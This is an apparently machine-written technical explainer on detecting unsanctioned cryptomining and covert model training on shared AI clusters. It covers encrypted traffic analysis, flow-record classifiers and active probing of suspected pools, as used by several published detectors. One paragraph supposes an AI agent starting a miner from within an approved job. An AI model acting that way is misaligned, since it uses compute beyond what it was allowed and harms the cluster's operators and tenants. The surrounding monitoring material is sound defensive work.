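# Detecting unsanctioned mining and training on AI clusters from encrypted traffic and active probing

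## What mining and training traffic look like when encrypted

Cryptocurrency mining is the computation by which machines compete to extend a currency's public ledger and earn newly issued coins. Most miners connect over the internet to a mining pool, a server that distributes work to many machines and shares the reward among them. Mining uses a great deal of electricity and hardware time, so it is profitable to mine on somebody else's machines, where the owner pays for both. *MineShark* (Xi, Fu and colleagues) cites a count that puts this practice, known as cryptojacking, at one-sixth of all malware incidents by the end of 2023. GPUs, the processors that train AI models, can also mine several currencies, which makes training clusters attractive to miners.

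An operator can detect mining by looking for traffic between a miner and its pool. If that traffic is encrypted, the operator can't read the messages but can still measure them. Some detectors use a classifier to flag connections whose packet sizes and timing resemble mining, then contact the suspected server to check whether it responds like a pool. The operator of an AI cluster may also want to detect covert training, which means training a model on the cluster without permission or while declaring another workload. How much the mining detectors help with either problem depends on what each activity's encrypted traffic looks like.

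### Flows, and what encryption leaves visible

Data crosses a network in packets. Each packet has a header, with the addresses and port numbers that routers need, and a payload with the contents. A flow is all packets exchanged between one pair of addresses and ports under one transport protocol. If a compute node opens a TCP connection from its port 51512 to port 443 of some outside server, every packet of that connection, in either direction, belongs to one flow. Five values identify it: two addresses, two ports and the protocol. (The usage varies a little. Claise, Trammell and Aitken (2013), in *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol*, describe the traditional five-value key as covering a single direction, so a system that follows them may hold two records for one conversation and has to pair them up.)

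A flow record summarizes a flow by listing its addresses, ports, times, and counts of packets and bytes, without any contents. Routers and dedicated probes produce these records and send them to a collector in the NetFlow or IPFIX format. Flow records are much cheaper to store than full traffic. Xi and colleagues calculate that a terabyte holds only 13 minutes of full traffic from a 10-gigabit-per-second link, whereas records of the same traffic take up a small fraction of that space. Dividing total bytes by total packets gives an average packet size, but the record doesn't include individual packet sizes or their order. The exporting device also usually splits a long connection into several records when a timer runs out. A detector that needs the sequence of packets therefore has to read a live copy of the traffic and record the size and arrival time of each packet.

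These connections are usually encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, which protects their contents against reading and tampering. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, states that TLS does not hide the length of the data it transmits. An observer can also still see the addresses and ports, and each packet's size, direction, arrival time and place in the sequence. Inferring what a connection carries from this information is called traffic analysis. According to Rescorla, it is particularly easy when the two sides choose from a small set of possible messages, as when a video server offers a fixed catalogue. Mining fits this description well, since a session consists of about half a dozen kinds of message. Applications can add padding to disguise message lengths, but TLS does not require it, and strong defences add delay and extra traffic.

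Server names and port numbers are less dependable clues. The opening message of a TLS connection normally contains the server's name in readable form, so a pool's domain name may be visible. In *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, Rescorla, Oku and colleagues specify a newer extension that encrypts this name, but they point out that the server's address can still reveal it unless many domains share the address or the server sits behind a common provider. Port numbers help even less. In *How to Detect Cryptocurrency Miners?*, Veselý and Žádník note that mining protocols have no port of their own, and that pool operators often pick 80, 443 or 25, the ports of ordinary web and mail traffic, to get past firewalls.

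### A mining session, message by message

Miners and pools usually communicate through Stratum, a protocol of short JSON messages sent over TCP, either in plain text or inside TLS. The miner takes a block of data from the pool, appends a number (the nonce) and computes a hash, a fixed-length value that nobody can predict without doing the computation. It repeats this with different nonces to find a hash below a certain target. The currency's own target is so strict that a single machine may never meet it. The pool therefore sets an easier one, and each result that meets the easier target is a share, which serves as evidence of work done and determines how much the miner earns.

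Grigg (2016), in *Zcash Stratum Protocol*, sets out the session for the currency Zcash, and the version for Bitcoin that the Bitcoin Wiki's *Stratum mining protocol* documents is much the same:

1. *Subscribe.* The miner opens a connection and sends `mining.subscribe`, with the name and version of its software. The server replies with a session identifier and the first part of the nonce, which keeps this miner's search apart from everyone else's.
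2. *Authorize.* The miner sends `mining.authorize` with a worker name and a password, and the server accepts or refuses. Some pools require no account at all, in which case the miner gives a cryptocurrency address for the payments instead of a username.
3. *Receive a job.* The server sends the target for shares and then `mining.notify`, which contains a job number, the hash of the previous block and the other fields the miner needs. The miner starts computing and the connection falls quiet.
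4. *Submit a share.* When a hash meets the target, the miner sends `mining.submit` with the job number and the nonce that worked.
5. *Receive confirmation.* The server replies that it accepts the share, or returns an error, for instance because the job is out of date or the share is a duplicate.

Steps 4 and 5 then repeat until the server sends a new job. If a flag in that job indicates that a new block has arrived, the miner should drop its old work at once. Lethean's *Stratum mining protocol* (2025), a copy of the documentation for the mining program XMRig, describes the variant for the currency Monero. In this variant, one `login` message replaces the first two steps, and the server's reply already includes the first job. The miner also sends a keepalive message so that a silent connection does not time out.

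Written without spaces, the example job in the Lethean document is about 265 bytes, the example submission about 230, and the confirmation about 60. These sizes hardly change over a session, because the fields that vary are hashes and nonces of fixed length. Encryption adds a small and nearly constant number of bytes to each message, so the messages get larger but their sizes remain distinct. Sizes differ between currencies and pools, but Xi and colleagues observe that messages of the same type keep the same size within one connection. The order is just as regular, since the pool sends a job, the miner sends some submissions, and the pool confirms each one.

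The timing has two sources. New jobs follow the growth of the currency's ledger, so the pool sets that pace. The pace of submissions depends on the miner's speed and on the target. If a miner computes H hashes per second, and the pool accepts any result up to T out of 2^256 possible values, the average number of submissions per second is

H × T / 2^256.

Each hash is an independent try, so the gaps between submissions vary randomly around their average. Mining traffic is therefore regular in its average rate and the order of its messages more than in its exact timing. At the example target in the Monero documentation, about one hash in 10,000 succeeds. A machine computing 1,000 hashes a second would then submit a share about every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day, and a day of submissions and confirmations would total roughly 2.5 megabytes before packet headers. A faster machine submits more often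 at the same target, but the pool can reduce that rate by raising the difficulty mid-session. Veselý and Žádník cite an earlier analysis of captured traffic, by D'Herdt, in which miners and servers communicated sparsely but often in cycles of 30 to 100 seconds. Network delays of a few milliseconds barely affect a pattern on that scale.

The connection also stays open for a long time. Grigg specifies that all communication for a session runs through a single open connection, and miners have no reason to disconnect because every confirmed share adds to their earnings. Veselý and Žádník found that such connections often last several hours. A pool connection is therefore long, sparse and repetitive, and the amount of data it carries is almost unrelated to the amount of computing behind it.

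A miner who expects surveillance can obscure some of these patterns. Veselý and Žádník describe miners that connect through a proxy, which may merge the traffic of many machines or alter it, and miners that hide the pool's address behind a virtual private network or the anonymity network Tor. Stratum V2, the successor protocol, also replaces the JSON text with binary messages to use less data, according to Stratum Protocol's *Discussion*, and the saved bandwidth would allow more frequent submissions. A classifier trained on the old protocol's message sizes and rates could not rely on either, although a miner would still have to receive jobs and return results.

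### The shared cluster and its unsanctioned uses

A training cluster consists of servers, or nodes, that commonly hold four or eight GPUs each. Users usually submit jobs to a scheduler, a program such as Slurm or Kubernetes, rather than logging in to a node and starting work there. They state how many GPUs they need and often for how long, and the scheduler queues the job until enough GPUs are free. On a shared cluster the users belong to different tenants, which may be research groups, departments or paying customers. The operator usually has no right to read their data and does not want to.

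Traffic on such a cluster takes two paths. A large training run spreads over many GPUs, which exchange intermediate results (gradients and activations) at every step over a fast internal network, so those packets never leave the building. Traffic between a job and the outside world passes through an outbound gateway, which often replaces the node's internal address with a public one. When it does, an observer beyond the gateway sees the same few addresses for the whole cluster. Only the operator, who holds the translation table, can trace a suspicious flow back to a node and, with the scheduler's log, to a job.

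The sensor's location therefore determines which traffic the operator can see. A sensor at the gateway captures outbound traffic, including any connection to a mining pool, but misses the internal exchange, while one on the internal network does the opposite. The operator can also monitor the GPUs directly through GPU telemetry, which reports each chip's power, temperature, memory and utilization without inspecting any packets.

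Unsanctioned miners can be insiders as well as outsiders who have broken in and installed mining malware. Veselý and Žádník name universities and technology centres as typical targets because they give their researchers and students free use of servers and a network. Xi and colleagues assume that both kinds of attacker have ordinary user access, keep mining until they are banned, and switch to another pool when the first stops responding. Both may run identical software and produce identical flows, but the response to them differs. Mining on an infrastructure machine suggests an infection, so the operator blocks it immediately, while the organization's own rules govern mining by a regular user.

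AI agents, meaning language models that write and run commands on their own to complete a task, add a third case that doesn't fit either description neatly. If an agent starts a miner, the connection comes from inside a job that the scheduler approved, under a valid account, and possibly without any person having intended it. The traffic at the gateway is still between a miner and a pool, so a detector for the first two cases should in principle work here too.

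Unlike mining, covert training doesn't involve a pool. The trained model can stay on the cluster's own disks, so there may be no outside server whose replies would confirm what the cluster is doing. Mining is out of place on an AI cluster whoever does it, but a covert training run may perform the same computation as a permitted run on the next node. The covert run is a violation because it lacks permission or was falsely declared, and the packets don't contain that information.

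### Why rare targets need a second stage

Even a good classifier runs into trouble when the thing it looks for is rare. Three quantities describe the situation. The base rate p is the share of all flows that really are mining. The recall r is the share of mining flows that the classifier flags. The false positive rate f is the share of harmless flows that it wrongly flags. Out of N flows, pN are mining, and the classifier flags prN of these. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and it flags (1 − p)fN of them. Precision, the share of flagged flows that truly are mining, is the first count divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

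precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

When p is tiny, (1 − p) is close to 1 and the harmless flows dominate the denominator unless f is tiny too. Mining seems to be about this rare. In the labelled data that Veselý and Žádník collected from a Czech academic network, about one in 1,300 combinations of client, server and port was mining (273, against 356,574 that were not). No comparable figure seems to exist for AI clusters.

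Suppose now that a second check examines every flagged flow, and that it keeps a share s of the true hits and a share q of the false ones. The overall recall becomes rs and the overall false positive rate becomes fq, so that

precision = prs / (prs + (1 − p)fq).

The formula holds even if the two stages tend to make mistakes on the same flows, because s and q refer only to flows that the classifier has already flagged. The ratio of true to false alarms is sometimes easier to work with. It equals p/(1 − p) × r/f × s/q, so each stage multiplies the ratio by its own factor.

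In a hypothetical example, 100 of a million flows are mining. A classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and a second stage keeps 90% of the classifier's true positives and one in a thousand of its false positives.

| | Mining flows | Harmless flows | Share that is mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
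| Confirmed by the second stage | 81 | 10 | 89% |

With the classifier alone, more than 99 in 100 alarms are false. At five minutes each, an analyst would need about 840 hours to check them all. To reduce the false alarms to ten without a second stage, the classifier would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000, which is hard to achieve with a statistical analysis of packet sizes.

Active probing means sending a suspected server a protocol's opening message and judging the server by its reply. It suits this role because its q can be very small, since an ordinary web server would not normally answer a subscription request with a mining job. Pools generally reply to unknown clients. In the session Grigg describes, the server responds to the subscription before the miner presents any credentials. In the Monero variant even a refusal is informative, since the example error in the Lethean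 document reports an invalid payment address. One probe can also classify every flow to the same server and port.

The weak spot is s. A pool may be offline when the probe arrives, or it may use a protocol the probe doesn't support, and the second stage then discards a correct alarm. The second stage also can't recover a flow that the classifier missed, which is an argument for making the first stage more sensitive and tolerating more false alarms. The result is hard to check as well. Xi and colleagues point out that precision and recall can't be computed in the usual way on live traffic, because it is unlabeled. An operator can easily count confirmed alarms but has no easy way to count the miners that were missed.

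The false positive rate, f, depends on the harmless traffic as well as the detector, so a rate measured on a university network full of web browsing and video may not hold on a training cluster. If legitimate jobs there, like miners, hold connections open for days and send small messages at intervals, for example to report progress to an outside dashboard, f rises. When the target is very rare, doubling f cuts precision nearly in half. The operator therefore needs to know how legitimate training resembles mining at each point of observation. At the GPU, both can keep a chip busy around the clock. On the internal network, a large training run sends a lot of traffic, while a miner sends almost none, as does a training job that fits on a single node.

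## The 2019 Brno detector: flow records confirmed by probing

In 2019, Veselý and Žádník of Brno University of Technology published a two-stage detector whose first stage needs only flow records. Šabík's 2017 master's thesis at the same university, *Detekce těžení kryptoměn pomocí analýzy dat o IP tocích*, had already proposed finding miners in such records. The 2019 detector added active probing to filter out false alarms.

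### Nine features and a decision tree

A long mining connection produces many flow records, so the detector groups records that share a client address, server address and server port, and classifies each group as a whole. Veselý and Žádník call such a group a triplet. The detector keeps running statistics for each triplet in memory, runs the classifier every 60 seconds, and drops a triplet after an hour without new records.

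The two researchers chose nine features after studying traffic from their own miners and from well-known pools. Their first classifier was a hand-made checklist:

| Feature of a triplet | Value that counts towards mining |
|---|---|
| Average bytes per packet | 35–80 or 105–110 |
| Average packets per flow record | below 5 or above 40 |
| Average packets per minute | 2–8 or 40–5,300 |
| Duration | over 300 seconds |
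| Records with ACK and PUSH flags | over 90% |
| Records with an RST flag | under 1% |
| Records with a SYN flag | under 5% |
| Records with a FIN flag | under 5% |
| Records whose source port is higher than the destination port | over 90% |

The flags are markers in the TCP header. SYN opens a connection, FIN closes it and RST aborts it, so a record from the middle of a long connection should contain none of the three. PUSH signals the receiving machine to pass the data to the application at once, which suits short, self-contained messages. Packet size was one of the more informative features. More than half of the mining triplets averaged 105 to 110 bytes per packet, compared with fewer than a tenth of the others. The port comparison barely separated the two groups. No single feature was good enough, so the checklist adds up the conditions a triplet meets and compares the score with a threshold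 set to catch about 90% of known miners.

A decision tree, which is a branching series of threshold tests, later replaced the checklist. One test, for example, is whether the average packet is smaller than 110 bytes. At each branch, the training algorithm (J48) picks the test that best separates mining from everything else. All nine features remain measurable under TLS.

Training the tree required labelled examples, which the detector largely produced itself:

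1. In the first round, a list of known pool servers and the researchers' own miners supplied the labels. The checklist came out of this data.
2. In the second, the checklist flagged triplets in new traffic and the probe confirmed or rejected them. The tree learned from the result.
3. In the third, the tree took over from the checklist and the detector labelled a final dataset.

The traffic came from the Czech national research and education network, which connects more than 400,000 users. Veselý and Žádník used traffic from three large organizations with over 50,000 users between them. The training set covers 15 minutes of February 2018, and only 273 of its triplets were mining, which gives the base rate of one in 1,300. The researchers gave the two classes equal weight in training because a tree could otherwise score above 99.9% accuracy by never flagging anything.

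In cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, the tree caught 95.3% of the mining triplets and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the others. The checklist caught 89.7% and wrongly flagged 8.6%. The tree's rates amount to about 260 true alarms and 9,300 false ones, a precision of under 3%. The tree would be close to useless as a detector on its own, but it reduces the candidates for probing from 357,000 to fewer than 10,000.

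The paper reports that the two stages together classified every triplet correctly. This result is circular because the same two stages produced the labels. A miner that both the tree and the server list missed would be labeled as harmless traffic, so even the 95.3% probably overestimates real recall somewhat.

### The probe, the server list and the pool catalog

The probe tries several queries on a suspected server, with variants for Bitcoin, Monero, Ethereum and Zcash, and runs them in parallel because some servers take a long time to reply or never do. (Ethereum abandoned mining in 2022, so one variant has lost its original target. CryptoCatch, a later detector, also relies on protocol-specific probes.)

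The detector records each verdict, positive or negative, in a list of servers. When another client contacts a listed server, the detector reuses the verdict instead of probing, so it needs fewer probes as the list grows. The list also improves recall. Suppose twenty machines mine at the same pool and the tree flags only one of them. One successful probe adds the pool to the list, and the other nineteen connections then match it even though the tree missed them. The list therefore partly overcomes the second stage's inability to recover what the first stage missed, but only if the tree flags at least one client of the pool or the pool is on the list from the start.

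sMaSheD is a public catalog of mining pools. Pools normally publish their server names and ports because miners need them to connect, and the catalog's maintainers copied this information by hand from the websites of large pools. In August 2018 the catalog covered 58 pools, with 212 servers at 987 addresses, for 15 currencies. According to Cagaš, users can look up a domain name, an address or a port. An organization too small to run its own detector can compare its flow records with the catalog or turn the catalog into a blocklist.

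The catalog runs its own probes, and they record one of three results:

- *DOWN*: the connection failed.
- *LISTEN*: the server accepted the connection but returned nothing useful, perhaps because it uses a different mining protocol or isn't a pool.
- *UP*: the server returned a valid mining message.

A full check of every address, port and protocol takes about an hour. The catalog's probe sends only a subscription request. To validate it, Veselý and Žádník ran the probe and a real mining program, cgminer, against the same 1,983 address and port combinations, and both identified the same mining servers. This is better evidence for the second stage than the perfect score because it doesn't depend on the detector's own labels. However, the test covered only alleged mining servers, so it provides little evidence of how often an unrelated server would pass. A pool port that accepts only TLS would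 probably be classified as LISTEN unless the probe set up encryption first, and the paper doesn't describe such a step.

No catalog of this kind is complete, because some pools are private and malware operators don't advertise theirs. Cloud providers also reassign addresses, so an address that hosts a mining server now may later belong to someone else's machine. The catalog therefore looks up each server name again periodically and keeps a history of results, which can later show whether an address hosted a pool on a given date. Guessing unlisted servers by combining pool domains with currency abbreviations and country codes mostly produced names that didn't exist.

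### The same loop for DNS over HTTPS

Little in this arrangement is specific to mining. *DNS Over HTTPS Detection Using Standard Flow Telemetry* (Jerabek, Hynek et al., 2023) applied it to encrypted DNS queries and cited the Brno detector as a precedent for the probing step. DNS is the system that translates domain names into addresses, and many organizations monitor DNS queries for signs of malware. DNS over HTTPS (DoH) encrypts these queries the same way as web pages, which makes them hard to tell apart from browsing.

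The detector checks each flow in up to four steps. It first looks up the server's address on a list of past verdicts. If the address is new, it dismisses any flow of fewer than 120 packets, because connection setup takes up most of a short flow and obscures the pattern. A classifier then sorts the longer flows using ratios of ordinary flow-record values, such as bytes per packet. Finally, the detector sends any suspected server a request to look up the domain `example.com`, which a DoH server will answer. The verdict stays on the list for 24 hours before the detector checks again.

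Without the packet minimum, the classifier would raise about 2.6 false alarms a second on a network with 10,000 flows per second, or more than 9,000 an hour. With it, only 20 false alarms remained in a test set of roughly 31,000 harmless flows. Most came from telemetry and analytics services embedded in web pages, whose traffic resembles a training job's progress reports.

Jerabek and colleagues tested the whole system on 254,788 DoH flows and 1,142,329 other flows. Precision was 100% and recall was 99.5%, with 1,147 DoH flows missed. The data was over a year old, so the researchers used its labels in place of live probes, which explains the precision and makes the recall more informative. Only about a tenth of the DoH flows were long enough to reach the classifier, so the address list must have caught nearly all the rest. Almost every missed flow was a short one that arrived before the first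 long flow to the same server.

The system forwarded only 110 flows for probing, of which 23 led to DoH servers. This is about 0.7 probes per second on a network with 10,000 flows per second. On traffic from a different network, recorded a year apart from the training data, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 97.5%. Someone who knew the 120-packet threshold could also keep every connection below it, with some loss of speed.

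### The objection that probing does not scale

Researchers connected with CESNET, which runs the Czech national research network, rejected live probing for mining detection. *Enhancing DeCrypto* (Koumar, Plný and Čejka, 2023) says that probing makes the Brno design "unsuitable for high-speed networks". Plný's bachelor's thesis, *Crypto-currency miner detection from extended IP flow data* (2022), gives more reasons: probing is slow, other networks may blacklist the prober as a scanner, and contacting strangers' servers raises an ethical question.

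The strength of the objection depends on how many servers need a probe. Plný raises it when considering a probe for every flow, which would be hopeless on a 100-gigabit-per-second link. The Brno detector probes only suspicious servers that aren't yet on its list. Its tree produced about 9,300 false alarms in 15 minutes, or ten a second, and it would need fewer probes than that where several alarms pointed to the same server. That load came from three organizations with an almost empty list, and a national network would produce several times as much. Neither CESNET paper measures the resources that probing uses, but the DoH result suggests that a better classifier and a cached list can bring the rate below one a second. Karel Hynek, who supervised Plný's thesis, co-authored that DoH detector a year later. MineShark has since provided more direct evidence against the objection by operating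 for ten months at a university gateway.

Plný's own work still relied on probing to label its data. Once a day, a script sent a Monero login message to the addresses and ports on public pool lists and kept those that answered in the expected format. Speed was not a problem with a few hundred servers a day. Traffic to the confirmed servers became the mining half of Plný, Hynek and Čejka's *CESNET-MINER22* (2022), a public dataset with 2,024,903 flows for designing detectors and 1,075,576 from a later period for evaluating them.

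### DeCrypto: several weak signals without a probe

DeCrypto, the detector that Plný built, replaces the probe with further passive evidence. It combines three sources:

- *Readable Stratum text.* The network's monitoring devices export the first 100 bytes of payload in each direction. If these contain Stratum keywords, DeCrypto flags the flow immediately.
- *The server name.* For the opening flow of a TLS connection, it searches the name for currency abbreviations and words such as "pool" or "mining". The score is 1 if both kinds appear, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.
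- *Flow statistics.* A random forest, which averages the votes of 100 decision trees, estimates the probability of mining from packet counts, sizes, gaps and durations.

To merge the forest's probability p with the name score s, DeCrypto uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence from separate sources. With only two possible answers, mining or not, the rule reduces to

combined probability = ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − s)).

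A score of 0.5 leaves p unchanged, a score of 1 raises any p above zero to 1, and a score of 0 lowers any p below one to 0. The server name therefore overrides the forest whenever it matches fully or not at all, so a pool with an innocuous name escapes this test. When no name is visible, as in the later records of a long connection, DeCrypto relies on the forest alone and requires a probability of at least 0.997. Plný chose this high threshold because administrators stop paying attention to a system that raises too many false alarms.

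On the whole design dataset, DeCrypto correctly flagged 621,201 mining flows, missed 72,036 and raised 1,323 false alarms. Ignoring flows with seven or fewer packets in either direction reduced the false alarms to 137, for a precision of 99.97% and a recall of 89%. The forest was trained on part of this data, so these figures somewhat overstate DeCrypto's accuracy.

DeCrypto did worse on encrypted mining. Readable Stratum text accounts for 567,138 of its correct detections, or 91%, and it caught only 43% of the mining flows without such text. Before Plný raised the threshold, the forest recalled about 96% of all mining flows in two later portions of the data, at 98% precision. The higher threshold was meant to keep false alarms rare, but it also removed much of that recall.

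DeCrypto went live on the national network on 1 April 2022 and also protects MetaCentrum, the Czech computing grid for researchers. In the first month it raised almost 100,000 alerts, and Plný found one false positive among them. Only about 300 of the alerts came from the server name and the forest, so the low false-positive count mostly shows how reliable keyword matching is when miners don't encrypt their traffic.

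The 2023 version, by Koumar and colleagues, also treats the flow records between a client and a service as a time series and looks for regular repetition, which encryption doesn't hide. The records arrive at uneven intervals, so the system uses a Lomb–Scargle periodogram, a method from astronomy that measures how well waves of different frequencies fit unevenly spaced observations. If a series has at least ten records and a clear period, the system computes 43 features, including the strength of the period, the typical record size and the typical gap between records. A classifier uses these features to estimate the probability of mining, and the system averages the result with its earlier estimates for the same pair of machines. It marks the flow as mining if the average is above 90%, clears it if the average is below 10%, and otherwise uses the original DeCrypto to classify it.

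With half-hour windows, this raised recall on the evaluation data from about 85% to 92.5% and cut the missed flows from 61,300 to 29,543. Six false alarms remained among 682,999 harmless flows, and precision was 99.998%. The periodic features need only standard flow records, but the combined system also uses the first bytes of payload when they are available.

### XMR-Ray: reconstructing Stratum from totals

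XMR-Ray, a detector for Monero mining from 2021, gets more out of standard flow records by using knowledge of the protocol. Stratum limits the combinations of messages that could have produced a record's total packets and bytes. In simplified form, a miner sends one packet for each submission and one short acknowledgment for each job and each confirmation it receives. If it receives J jobs and makes S submissions, all of them confirmed, then leaving keepalives aside,

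packets sent = J + 2S

bytes sent = a(J + S) + bS,

where a is the size of an acknowledgment and b the size of a submission.

Suppose a is 52 bytes and a record has 7 packets and 1,054 bytes. Three solutions fit: one job with three submissions of 282 bytes, three jobs with two submissions of 397 bytes, or five jobs with one submission of 742 bytes. The next record has 6 packets and 772 bytes, so the submission size b can only be 282 or 512, because the third option doesn't give a whole number. Only 282 fits both records. XMR-Ray repeats this for many possible values of a and also uses the traffic sent by the pool. The same message sizes keep recurring as solutions in mining traffic, while no solution dominates in other traffic.

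These patterns, with other measures of size and rate, form 110 features for each half-hour window. XMR-Ray passes them to a one-class classifier, which learns what mining looks like and rejects anything else. The developers trained it on about 4,000 hours of their own mining traffic from 25 public pools, with no ordinary traffic. An operator can therefore install the detector without collecting users' traffic for training, which is an advantage on a cluster with many tenants.

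XMR-Ray's developers tested it on a month of traffic from a company with about 10,000 machines, into which they had inserted mining sessions. It detected 98.94% of the mining windows and wrongly flagged 0.05% of the others, about three false alarms a day. Although it had been trained only on unencrypted mining, it also recognized 98% of mining windows encrypted with TLS. Detection fell to about 90% when the miner used a mining proxy, and to roughly half when a modified miner made the pool send error messages of random length.

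XMR-Ray ran for two weeks at a university with around 100,000 machines, where it examined 2.2 million long connections and flagged 52. The developers confirmed five as mining, four of which ran through proxies, and couldn't confirm the other 47. If those 47 were all false positives, the false positive rate was 0.002%, but precision was still below 10% because mining was so rare.

The precision figures for these detectors come from datasets with very different shares of mining. The formula for precision puts them on a common footing, if one assumes that one item in 1,300 is mining, as in the Brno data:

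| Detector, without probing | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at one in 1,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brno decision tree | 95.3% | 2.6% | 3% |
| XMR-Ray | 98.9% | 0.054% | 58% |
| DeCrypto, with packet minimum | 89.1% | 0.014% | 83% |
| DeCrypto, 2023 version | 92.5% | 0.0009% | 99% |

The comparison is rough because the Brno detector counts triplets, DeCrypto counts flows and XMR-Ray counts half-hour windows. Both versions of DeCrypto also benefit from the readable Stratum text that was common in 2022, and would do worse where miners encrypt their traffic.

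MineShark and CryptoCatch again use a classifier followed by a live probe, as the Brno detector did. This lets an operator set the classifier to catch more of the encrypted mining that DeCrypto missed.

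## MineShark: ten months at a university gateway

MineShark keeps the Brno detector's two stages but changes both. Its classifier uses the size and arrival time of individual packets, in order, instead of totals from flow records. A filter pools the evidence from all suspicious flows to the same server before any probing. Xi and colleagues, most of them at Zhejiang University, ran the system on live traffic at their campus gateway from March to December 2023.

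### Measured patterns of mining traffic

Such a classifier can use message sizes, which *CJ-Sniffer* (Feng, Li and Sisodia, 2022) measured earlier over about 750 hours of mining on hardware ranging from laptop processors to GPUs. Job messages were at least 285 bytes and submissions were usually more than 200. All messages were less than half the size of a full packet, which is about 1,500 bytes.

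Caprolu, Raponi and colleagues (2019), in *Cryptomining Makes Noise*, compared miners of three currencies over 832 packets in each direction:

| Currency | Median packet received | Median packet sent | Median gap, received | Median gap, sent | Time to send 832 packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytecoin | 131 bytes | 66 bytes | 2.4 s | 0.4 s | 43 min |
| Monero | 131 bytes | 66 bytes | 14.0 s | 6.1 s | 175 min |
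| Bitcoin | 125 bytes | 66 bytes | 0.3 s | 0.4 s | 134 min |

A bare TCP acknowledgment is typically 66 bytes, so at least half of the packets each miner sent probably contained no message. Packet sizes barely differ between currencies, but the gaps between packets vary widely, which is a problem for any detector that relies on timing alone.

Mining also sends little traffic. In *A Lightweight IoT Cryptojacking Detection Mechanism in Heterogeneous Smart Home Networks* (2022), Tekiner, Acar and Uluagac measured 19.7 packets a second from their busiest miner, a powerful server. That was 72% below the lowest rate among the five kinds of ordinary internet traffic they used for comparison. But some harmless traffic is just as light. Feng and colleagues list clock synchronization, DNS, notification services and the control traffic of household devices as regular enough to be hard to tell from mining.

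### From packets to a score

MineShark keeps a buffer for each open flow and adds the size and arrival time of every packet. Once either direction has accumulated 50 packets, it turns the buffer into a matrix with four rows and N columns, where N is 50. Two rows hold the packet sizes in each direction, and the other two hold the delays between successive packets. Xi and colleagues illustrate the idea with a short stretch of mining in which a job is 302 bytes, a submission 217, a confirmation 105 and an acknowledgment 66:

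| Row | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbound sizes | 302 | 66 | 105 | 66 | 105 |
| Outbound sizes | 66 | 217 | 66 | 217 | 66 |
| Inbound delays | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Outbound delays | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

In the first row, the pool sends a job, acknowledges a submission, confirms it, and then acknowledges and confirms a second one. The second row shows the miner's side of the same exchange. Averaging over the window would lose this alternation, which persists across currencies and machines because it follows from the protocol.

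A convolutional neural network processes the matrix by sliding small pattern detectors, called filters, across it. Each of the 20 filters in the first layer covers two rows and 20 columns and moves down two rows at a time, so it relates inbound sizes to outbound sizes, or inbound delays to outbound delays, but never a size to a delay. The 100 filters in the second layer combine the size patterns with the timing patterns. Further layers reduce the result to a single score, and a window that scores above 2 counts as positive.

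The Monero miner that Caprolu and colleagues measured sent a packet every 12.6 seconds on average, so filling a 50-packet window would take about ten and a half minutes. The average mining connection at the Zhejiang gateway lasted 1.9 hours, long enough to fill about eleven windows at that rate.

A single positive window makes a flow suspicious, which favours recall but produces more false alarms. Xi and colleagues also prioritised recall when choosing the model, with speed as a constraint. In their test on disguised mining, the convolutional network had a recall of 97.3% and handled 1.5 million packets a second. A support vector machine, a simpler classifier, handled 2.5 million packets a second but had a recall of only 76.2%. An LSTM, a network designed for sequences, reached 98.0% recall but handled only one million packets a second.

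The gateway produced about 10,000 matrices a second. A CPU took 0.08 milliseconds to process each one, so it could handle 12,500 a second, which left little room for peaks. A GPU cut the time to about 0.006 milliseconds per matrix. In a stress test with eight input queues, the system kept up with 92 gigabits per second.

### From flagged flows to a ranked list of servers

When a flow becomes suspicious, MineShark scans up to twenty of its packets for mining keywords, which can identify unencrypted mining immediately. It also adds the flow to a correlation graph, which groups suspicious flows by internal address and port, then by external address and port, and links external addresses that share a domain name.

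The graph's first use is to discard servers that only occasionally resemble a pool. A suspicious flow with exactly one positive window counts as a harmless visit, because real mining would normally keep triggering the model. Flows without a positive window never enter the graph. For each external address,

harmless-visit ratio = harmless visits / all suspicious flows to that address.

MineShark treats an address as benign if the ratio of flows with only one positive window to all its suspicious flows exceeds 0.9. For example, a popular website with 194 such flows out of 200 would have a ratio of 0.97, so MineShark would drop the address, along with the six flows that looked more like mining. A mining pool with one such flow out of five would have a ratio of 0.2 and remain under suspicion. In the deployment, 98% of the addresses labeled risky had ratios below 0.9, and over 98% of the benign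 ones had a ratio of exactly 1. The labels probably came in part from the same rule, so these figures show a wide gap between the two groups but don't measure the rule's accuracy.

The ratio gives little information about an address with only one or two visits. A single short mining connection could have a ratio of 1, so MineShark also uses probes to avoid dismissing a real pool. The labels stabilized about five days after the filter started, by which time the popular services that often triggered the model had accumulated enough visits.

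MineShark then ranks the remaining addresses by three features:

- *Duration* is the length of the longest suspicious flow to the address. About 74% of suspicious connections lasted less than ten minutes.
- *Model score* adds up the scores of the flows that were not harmless visits. Mining connections averaged 13.8, while 62% of suspicious connections had a negative average.
- *Parallel visits* counts the internal addresses that contacted the server within two hours. No more than two machines mined at the same pool at once, whereas fewer than 20% of benign addresses had so few visitors. (Many infected nodes on one cluster could break this rule.)

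The system ranks addresses that stand out on all three features first, then those that stand out on two, then one. It adjusts the model score for the harmless-visit ratio τ by multiplying the sum by 1 + τ or 1 − τ. Xi and colleagues use 1 + τ for positive sums and 1 − τ for negative ones, but this would raise the score of an address with many harmless visits. They say they intend to lower it, which requires the opposite signs, so the printed formula is probably a mistake.

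MineShark probes suspected servers both in plain text and over TLS. It chooses ports based on *Under the Dark*, a survey of hidden pools by Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023). It normally probes an unconfirmed address once, and probes a confirmed pool daily to check that it is still running. A probe can miss a real pool by using the wrong port or message format, so MineShark keeps addresses that don't respond on its list for further monitoring or manual review. *CryptoCatch* (2026) addresses such misses with separate templates for common protocols.

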